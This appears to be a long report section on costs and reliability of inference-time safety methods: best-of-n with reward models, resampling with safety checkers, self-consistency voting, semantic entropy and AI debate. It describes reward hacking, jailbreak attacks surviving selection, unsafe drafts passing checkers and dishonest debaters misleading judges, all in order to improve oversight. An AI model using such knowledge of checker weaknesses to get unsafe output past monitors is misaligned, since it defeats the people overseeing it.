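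Qiu and colleagues tested best-of-n against an attack that forces the answer to begin with a few compliant words. Llama 3 8B generated the answers, and a small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored them. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, roughly half of the attacks still succeeded. With the same compute, about 70% and 80% succeeded against two more elaborate methods, which score unfinished answers and extend the promising ones. These methods work well on reasoning problems, but here they used too much compute on calls to the scorer. The researchers got much better results by training a reward model to score every possible next token in a single call.

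### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model's score reflects both the quality of an answer and the model's own error, so picking the highest-scoring answer favors those the model has overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

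If an answer's true quality and the reward model's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of the apparent gain is real. The best of 16 answers is then 1.25 standard deviations better than average in true quality, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. More draws still help under these assumptions. They make the result worse only if the errors behave differently among extreme answers, for example because the reward model scores long, confident text highly whether or not it is right.

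Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that this does happen. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard." They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, then used those to pick the winners. As $n$ grew, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell. It followed

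$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how quickly selection helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly the errors catch up. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a better reward model that halves $\beta$ quadruples the divergence at the peak. If the best number of answers had been 16, it would rise to about 4,200, but the gain in quality at the peak would only double. Few operators would pay for 4,200 answers, so they would benefit mainly from a higher score at the number they can afford.

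Gao and colleagues also tried a guarded model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from best-of-n, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the same reward model as the guarded model improves, although two small models are not much evidence about today's models.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how the limit depends on the training data. If annotators have compared $M$ pairs of answers, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

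$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ D_{KL})}$$

In a test with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the predicted dependence on $M$, the number of comparisons, fit well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. The formula also implies that the useful number of answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that number, cheaper tokens let an operator draw more answers but don't make the chosen answer any better. Cheaper tokens might still help indirectly if a strong model can supply the comparisons, as one did in this experiment.

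The decline can be steep. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer each reasoning problem up to 512 times. It also tested a remedy called caution, which trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score accurately, so the system lowers the answer's score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws and at 512.

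| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, falling to 71.5 | 82.6, falling to 81.1 | 81.3, falling to 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, falling to 8.5 | 12.3, falling to 10.1 | 13.6, falling to 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, falling to 1.7 | 18.5, falling to 11.0 | 22.9, falling to 22.1 |

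In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong calculation about laundry first among 1,000 answers. Adding caution with an extra network moved it to 996th place. That network takes about as much compute to run as the reward model, so it adds little when the reward model is small.

On the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model altogether. This shows how badly a reward model can fail outside its training data. It also shows a weakness of the method, which mainly favors typical answers. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning. If a jailbreak makes unsafe answers typical, the method might favor them.

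Operators can also stop adding answers before the true reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, which makes the best $n$ easy to find with a sample of trustworthy scores. They also tested a rule that picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. As $\lambda$ increases, the choice goes from nearly random to ordinary best-of-n. In a simulation where the reward model misjudged only the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 answers.

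Researchers disagree about how much best-of-n needs fixing. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that in bad cases the loss from an imperfect reward model grows with the square root of the number of answers, up to a ceiling, and proposes a more pessimistic selection rule that avoids this. But Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate, which is how often its answers beat the model's ordinary ones. Win rate may be a good measure of everyday helpfulness, but it is less suitable for safety because it counts a slightly worse answer and one that helps someone build a weapon as one loss each.

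### Filtering for safety, then choosing the best

Picking the most helpful of the drafts that pass a safety check can go wrong, as *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* shows. Suppose that 1% of drafts are unsafe, pass the safety check anyway and score higher for helpfulness than any safe draft. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one such draft appears, which has probability

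$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each draft independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe and still passing the safety check, the chance of getting at least one such draft is 1% for a single draft, 15% for 16 drafts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The check is as accurate as before, but searching through more drafts for the most helpful answer turns up more of its mistakes.

The assumption that unsafe drafts score higher is plausible for harmful requests, since a reward model trained on helpfulness may score detailed instructions above a refusal. It is less plausible for innocent requests. In the paper's experiments with language models, the chance that an unsafe draft outranked every safe one rose with $n$. The proposed remedy spreads the choice over more of the accepted drafts instead of always taking the top one. This limits how much selection can magnify the check's mistakes, but unsafe drafts that pass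 the check can still be chosen.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lets safety influence the ranking itself. One model scores helpfulness, $r$, another scores harm, $c$, and the system returns the draft with the highest value of

$$r - \lambda c$$

The operator sets a limit on average harm and uses the smallest $\lambda$ that meets it, because a larger one would needlessly reduce helpfulness. A dangerous draft that scores only slightly above the harm threshold is then ranked against safer ones. But the limit applies to average harm as the harm model measures it, so the method can still allow a few very bad answers.

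### Paying for fewer complete answers

Many drafts look bad long before they are finished. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) scores drafts while the model is still writing them and drops the weakest. If 16 drafts each reach 250 tokens and only the best 4 continue to 1,000, the model writes 7,000 tokens instead of 16,000. At Fable 5.2 prices, the request costs about 37 cents instead of 73, plus the cost of the extra scoring.

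Dropping weak answers before they are finished can discard the one that would have scored highest, because developers normally train reward models on complete answers. This is riskier for safety than for style, since a draft may open with a warning and then give the dangerous instructions anyway. The system should therefore score the surviving answers again once they are complete.

Choosing the best continuation one block at a time can save more compute. Beirami and colleagues report that this reaches a similar balance of reward and divergence with about a tenth as many drafts. But it calls the scorer more often, and frequent scorer calls made the search methods that Qiu and colleagues tested inefficient.

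Training the model to imitate its own best-of-n output saves the most computation at inference. *Faster WIND* (2024) gives the large amount of computation needed to draw $n$ answers as the reason for doing this. *BOND* trains the model until the probabilities of its ordinary answers roughly match $P_n(y)$. After training, the model writes one answer per request. Meta similarly used best-of-n answers as examples for further training of Llama 2.

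Drawing 16 answers adds about 62 cents to an ordinary request. If the training cost $1 million, it would pay for itself after about 1.6 million requests, a small number for a popular model. Running plain best-of-n on every request to such a model makes little sense if training can capture most of the benefit.

But with imitation, the reward model no longer scores each answer before the user sees it. The trained model has only learned what usually scored well, so it may still give a bad answer to an unusual prompt. Imitation also trains any errors in the reward model into the guarded model, whereas an operator running best-of-n can replace a faulty reward model the same day. Training is therefore a good substitute for best-of-n on ordinary requests, but some check on the finished answer is still worth having.

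### Redrawing only rejected answers

Resampling costs much less than best-of-n because most requests need only one draft. Researchers have also studied resampling for use with models that may be working against their users.

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are unsafe, and that a checker misses 20% of the unsafe ones and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. It accepts a draft with probability

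$$s = 0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.9742$$

If the system keeps redrawing until the checker accepts a draft, the share of unsafe answers that reach users is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.20}{0.9742} \approx 0.41\%$$

The model writes an average of $1/0.9742$, or about 1.026, drafts per request, so 2.6% more drafts reduce unsafe answers by almost four fifths. At Fable 5.2 prices, the extra drafts cost about 0.1 cents per request, while a separate checker would cost 7.2 cents. Checking therefore accounts for nearly all of the expense, and a much cheaper checker would make the whole method cheap.

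Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a good answer when the system draws up to $N$ drafts:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Here $a$ is the probability that a draft is good and the checker accepts it, which is 0.9702 in this example. As the number of drafts grows, the formula's value rises toward a limit of $a/s$, or 99.59%. Three drafts nearly reach that limit, leaving about 17 requests in a million without an accepted answer. To exceed it, the operator needs a better checker or a guarded model that writes fewer unsafe answers.

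Refusing whenever the checker rejects the first draft would be just as safe as redrawing, with 0.40% of requests getting an unsafe answer. But it would also refuse 2.6% of requests, most of which get an answer with redrawing. That 2.6% includes about 1 percentage point where the checker wrongly rejected a good answer.

### Prompts that fail on every draw

This arithmetic assumes that each draft independently has a 2% chance of being unsafe. But the 2% could also arise because 2% of prompts always produce unsafe answers and the rest never do. In that case, redrawing until the checker accepts a draft eventually lets an unsafe answer through on every bad prompt, because the checker catches only 80% of unsafe drafts.

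| What the system does | Unsafe answers if every draft has a 2% risk | Unsafe answers if 2% of prompts always fail | Drafts per request in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 2.00% | 2.00% | 1.00 |
| Refuses after the first rejection | 0.40% | 0.40% | 1.00 |
| Draws up to 3 drafts, then refuses | 0.41% | 0.98% | 1.04 |
| Redraws until the checker accepts | 0.41% | 2.00% | 1.09 |

When the same prompts always fail, unlimited redrawing uses 9% more drafts and gives no protection. An operator can avoid most of this by treating a rejection as evidence about the prompt. In this example, the chance that the prompt is one that always fails is 62% after one rejection and over 99% after two. It therefore makes sense to redraw at most once before refusing or using a fallback.

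Real prompts lie somewhere between these extremes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 settings for the randomness. The model's safety decision changed at least once on 32% of the prompts and stayed the same on the rest. Most of the consistent decisions were presumably refusals, since the model refused 83% of the time overall. Still, the results suggest that redrawing can help with some prompts and makes little difference to many others.

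Iyengar measured a similar effect in mathematics. Llama 3 8B solved problems 27% of the time on average, so ten independent attempts should have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of problems. They did so for only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much, since Gemma 7B tended to fail on the same problems. Adding more checkers has a similar limit, because AI judges also made the same mistakes. On one test, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight judges.

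The worst prompts matter more as a model gets more users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each prompt its own probability of producing a bad answer and finds that the highest of these probabilities drives the risk at scale. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the worst prompts, and each redraw gives them another chance to get past the checker.

Unlimited redrawing wouldn't be a good idea even if compute were free. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs and redraw until one passed a set of imperfect tests. They treated compute as free, gave a correct program one point, and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed. When mistakes carried a penalty, the best limit was often fewer than 10 attempts, because the problems that needed many attempts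 were also the ones where a passing program was most likely to be wrong. For some weak models with high penalties, it was best to make no attempts at all.

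## Does asking the same question many times catch errors?

Best-of-n and resampling need a second model to judge the answers. An operator without one can compare the answers with each other instead. This catches mistakes that change from one attempt to the next, such as an invented date, but not mistakes the model repeats every time.

### Taking a vote

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They had a model reason through each problem 40 times, with some randomness, and returned the most common final answer. Arithmetic accuracy improved for all four models they tested. For example, Google's PaLM went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, according to a survey, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

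If each answer is independently right with probability $p$, the majority of five answers is right with probability of at least

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote over 5 answers is right 84% of the time, and a vote over 15 is right 95% of the time. Voting can work even when the model is usually wrong. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and the wrong answers are all different, a large vote still picks the right one. But if one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick it, even though a single answer would have a 30% chance of being right.

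A majority vote can't correct a misconception that the model repeats in all five attempts. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time overall, but has a fixed misconception about 20% of the questions and answers the rest correctly 87.5% of the time. Voting over five attempts then raises its accuracy to 79%, compared with 84% if every attempt had an independent 70% chance of being right, and no number of attempts can raise it above 80%.

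### Measuring disagreement

A vote returns an answer even when the model is guessing. For safety, it may be more useful to detect this, so that the system can warn the user or decline to answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to do so for answers written in ordinary sentences. Their method targets what they call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

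The method draws about ten answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model judges, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0. Ten answers that split by meaning into groups of 7, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of 2.30 nats.

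Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and mathematics. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. This figure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Three alternatives, including entropy calculated from the exact wording and a probe trained on right and wrong answers, scored about 0.69 or 0.70.

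An AUROC of 0.79 is useful but still leaves many errors undetected. Some failures come from how the method groups answers. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998," the method treated these as different answers and wrongly reported a confabulation.

Longer texts take more work to check. The researchers split short biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and generated three new answers to each question. The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, so even with one question per claim, each biography needed more than 20 extra answers on average.

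Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that, for ordinary questions, sampling several answers takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating one. As with best-of-n, the multiplier is smaller when the prompt is long. At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, ten answers to the ordinary request of 8,000 input tokens cost about 48 cents, or 4.6 times as much as one. If the model also writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning each time, ten answers cost almost nine times as much as one.

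### Predicting disagreement from one answer

Kossen and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this cost. For each training question, they sampled ten answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether the entropy would be high or low. Once the probe is trained, the model generates only one answer per question. The probe can also work before the model generates anything, so a system could decline to answer a question without generating an answer first.

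In one check, the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although the probe had not been trained on such passages.

A probe can also be trained directly on whether answers are right. This probe and the entropy probe did about equally well on familiar types of question. On new types, the entropy probe's AUROC was 8 to 11 points higher for short answers and 2 to 6 points higher for long ones. This matters because users ask many types of question. Full sampling was still more accurate than either probe.

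An entropy probe also misses the same kind of error as the repeated sampling it approximates. It is trained to predict whether the model's answers would disagree, so it should rate a confident misconception as safe.

### When the model repeats its mistake

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on such errors, slightly worse than chance, and 0.88 on errors that varied. Self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more common as models got larger.

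Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. He used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. Separate reasoning and ordinary models usually differ in size and training as well, which would confound the comparison. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same.

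In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers matched. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 59% without. Picking at random among the nine wrong options would give 11%. The increase remained when Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each condition.

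Voting still has some use for reasoning models despite this, because they also make fewer mistakes. Problems that the model got right less than half the time made up 37% of the total without reasoning and 14% with it. On a standard mathematics test, taking a vote among eight answers instead of relying on one removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and ordinary models. Because the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove, they gained only about 1 percentage point, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary models.

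Results from a law school entrance exam are similar. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared one answer with a vote among five on 1,037 questions. The six strongest models gained between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points, and when they missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times. The paper calls these gains negligible, which seems too dismissive from a safety point of view. GPT-5's accuracy rose only from 97.3% to 99.0%, but the vote corrected 18 of its 28 errors and introduced no new ones. For Claude Opus 4, the vote corrected 13 errors and introduced 4.

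Voting can also lower accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote among 64 answers with a single answer from small models on GPQA Diamond, the science exam. For the two models whose results Althoubi cites, voting lowered accuracy on 57% and 66% of the questions. Any drop in the overall score could be much smaller, because accuracy on a question the model gets right 5% of the time can fall by at most 5 points. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains on newer models level off early and sometimes reverse with many samples, while the cost keeps rising in proportion to the number of samples.

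An operator would therefore like to use voting only on the questions where it helps. In the small-model study, the two signals that take the least compute, agreement among a few answers and the model's uncertainty about each token, both failed to identify those questions. Althoubi tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to confident answers, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and test beat a plain majority vote once he corrected for the number of comparisons.

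### Asking different models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. Some of this agreement has an obvious cause, such as one model being a version of another. But a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed.

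*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select that answer. Some of the shortfall probably comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, rather than from shared errors.

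Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If $k$ forecasters have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

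With three forecasters, the variance falls by 53% if their correlation is 0.2, but by only 15% if it is 0.77. At 0.77, even an unlimited number of models would reduce the variance by only 23%. A second opinion from another AI model is much less useful than one from another person with the same error rate.

### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

Sampling is meant to detect guesses after the model has made them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links confabulation to training that rewards models for answering fluently rather than for declining to answer when they should. If that link is right, a developer could reduce guessing by changing the training, which would add no cost per request.

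Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

A rate of 59% therefore means that when a model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported that rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

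The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table combines these figures with those for Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The guessing rate for Fable and the accuracy for Opus are calculated from their net scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
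| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable gives the most right answers, but it also gives about six times as many wrong answers as Argon. If a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good, Argon is the better choice, even though it fully answers only half of these questions.

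These differences probably come mostly from training, since all four are leading models from the same few months. Guessing also doesn't fall automatically as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's reduction in guessing may have lowered accuracy, since a model that declines more often will sometimes decline a question it would have got right. Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

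Training and sampling may also catch different errors. A model can only learn to decline a question if it has some internal signal that it lacks the answer. Both methods would probably miss an error that the model makes consistently and with high confidence. Correcting that kind of error takes outside evidence, such as a document the model can look up.

### What the extra answers are worth

Whether sampling is worth the money depends on how much harm an error would do. At Fable 5.2 prices, four extra answers add about 17 cents to an ordinary request. If voting prevented errors on 1.7% of requests, as it did for GPT-5 on the law school questions, each prevented error would cost just under $10. That is too much for a casual question about a film, but very little for a drug dose or a clause in a contract. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy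 as a safety gate in medicine, where a flagged answer could go to a doctor.

Cheaper inference helps here even though the multiplier stays the same. If all token prices fell tenfold, preventing an error would cost about $1, and more questions would be worth asking several times.

For everyday traffic, a company that can read its model's activations would do better to run a probe on every request and draw extra answers only when the probe predicts that the answers will disagree. Drawing nine more answers for 5% of requests adds 18% to the bill, while drawing them for every request adds 360%. A company that rents a closed model can't use a probe or retrain the model to abstain, but it can choose a model that rarely guesses. It can also use repeated sampling, since that needs only the text of the answers, and reserve it for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

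## What would debate cost, and does it work well enough to pay for?

Asking a model the same question again can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Debate might reveal it, because it gives a second copy of the model a reason to look for that mistake. But a full debate costs several times as much as a plain answer, and in several experiments a single round of argument worked about as well as three.

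### Why lying should be harder than catching a lie

In debate, two agents argue before a judge. The method rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

In one of their examples, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can't count them. Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. A dishonest Alice has to defend a false claim at every step, while the judge only has to add and subtract, then test whether that number is prime.

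Irving and colleagues compare debate to the classes computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. A judge working alone can answer only questions it can work out in a reasonable time (the class P). If it sees a proposed solution, it can also check answers it could never have found, as with a huge sudoku (NP). If it watches a debate between perfect players with enough rounds, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly.

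In their first, much simpler experiment, two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents couldn't fake a pixel, and Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the agents can't reveal false evidence.

The original theory of debate assumed that the honest agent could do an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest agent needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially more.

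The other weakness is the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, and Bob may fail to find the false one even if he knows it is there. In the protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob only has to give a probability for each subclaim. Alice then picks an estimate she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob can therefore express doubt about an argument without locating the flaw. The protocol needs an extra condition, called stability, to be useful, but an honest Bob can beat a false argument even when that condition fails.

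### What one debate costs

Suppose a question is 2,000 tokens long and two debaters take three turns each, writing 300 tokens per turn. They write 1,800 tokens in total. Before each turn, the debater reads the question and everything said so far, so together they read

$$6 \times 2{,}000 + 300 \times (0+1+2+3+4+5) = 16{,}500$$

tokens. The judge then reads the question and the transcript, another 3,800 tokens. For a plain answer, the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300. The table uses Claude Fable 5.2 prices for every model and ignores the cost of the judge's one-word verdict.

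| Arrangement | Tokens written | Tokens read by models | Cost | Multiple of a plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 300 | 2,000 | 2.8 cents | 1 |
| Answer, one critique, AI judge | 600 | 6,900 | 7.9 cents | 2.8 |
| Three-round debate, AI judge | 1,800 | 20,300 | 23.4 cents | 8.4 |
| The same debate with a shared cache | 1,800 | 20,300, mostly from the cache | 12.1 cents | 4.3 |
| Three-round debate, human judge | 1,800 | 16,500 | $5.60 | 200 |

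Most of the text the debaters read is repeated. If both are copies of the same model, they can share a KV cache, as long as each prompt starts with the shared text and ends with the debater's own instructions. Only the first 2,000 tokens are then billed at full price. The other 14,500 cost 0.3 cents instead of 11.6, which almost halves the cost of the debate.

Private reasoning can easily cancel that saving. In most of the experiments below, the debaters reason before each statement in text the judge doesn't see. At 1,000 tokens per debater per turn, this reasoning would add 24 cents, more than the rest of the debate costs without a cache. As with best-of-n, cheaper tokens don't change the multiple.

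### The judge's time

The table's $5.40 for a human judge comes from an experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They paid judges $35 an hour and collected 6,476 judgments in a little over 1,000 hours, or about nine minutes each. Their transcripts had at most 900 words, about a third less than the debate in the table, so judging that debate might cost more.

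With a human judge, the debaters account for less than 4% of a debate's cost. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the total would fall only from $5.60 to $5.42. At these rates, judging a billion answers would cost more than $5 billion in wages.

Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, so people would need to judge only some debates. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were right 88% of the time and the best AI judge 76%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ordinary AI judges (69.8%) did about as well as people (70.1%), and AI judges with human-like personas did better (78.5%).

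Some models also seem to use debates better than others. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments about scientific and technological discoveries, five with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Claude's drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but an operator should test its own judge before paying for debates.

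Another approach is to have people read much less. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. For a calculation with $s$ steps, they prove that

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits are enough. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and 3 more to check it.

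Alice has to write a million results to save the judge that work, so the protocol uses more machine output to save human attention, which becomes more worthwhile as tokens get cheaper. But the proof assumes perfect debaters and a calculation that anyone can check one step at a time. A judge probably can't decide whether legal advice is sound by reading a few words of it.

### When the judge can't see the evidence

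Debate has done best in experiments where the debaters have information the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Only the debaters could read the story. The judge chose between two answers after three rounds of argument, and a simple program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, the researchers also tested a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

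| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | At least 89% (estimate from earlier work) |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example by drawing up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. This result is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can trust the quotations.

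For an operator, though, the last row matters most. A model can read a 7,000-token story for 5.6 cents at Fable 5.2 prices, which is less than the debate costs, and it then answers more accurately. An operator should therefore let the checker read the evidence whenever it can. Hiding the story was meant to imitate a future in which AI systems know things that people can't take in.

### When the judge can see everything

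*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, using about 5 million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. On every task, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The single adviser is a weak baseline, because it again had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

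A judge that answers the question without help is a harder baseline for debate to beat. On text questions without a hidden document, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges perform worse. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and neither did generating four versions of each argument and keeping the best. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit when nothing was hidden from the judge.

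Kenton and colleagues found a clearer advantage for debate when the models could choose which answer to defend. A single adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge was much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones, which is often a good tradeoff for safety.

Results with newer models are more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second copy agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much better the judge did with debate than with a single adviser that defended its own solution. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

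| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
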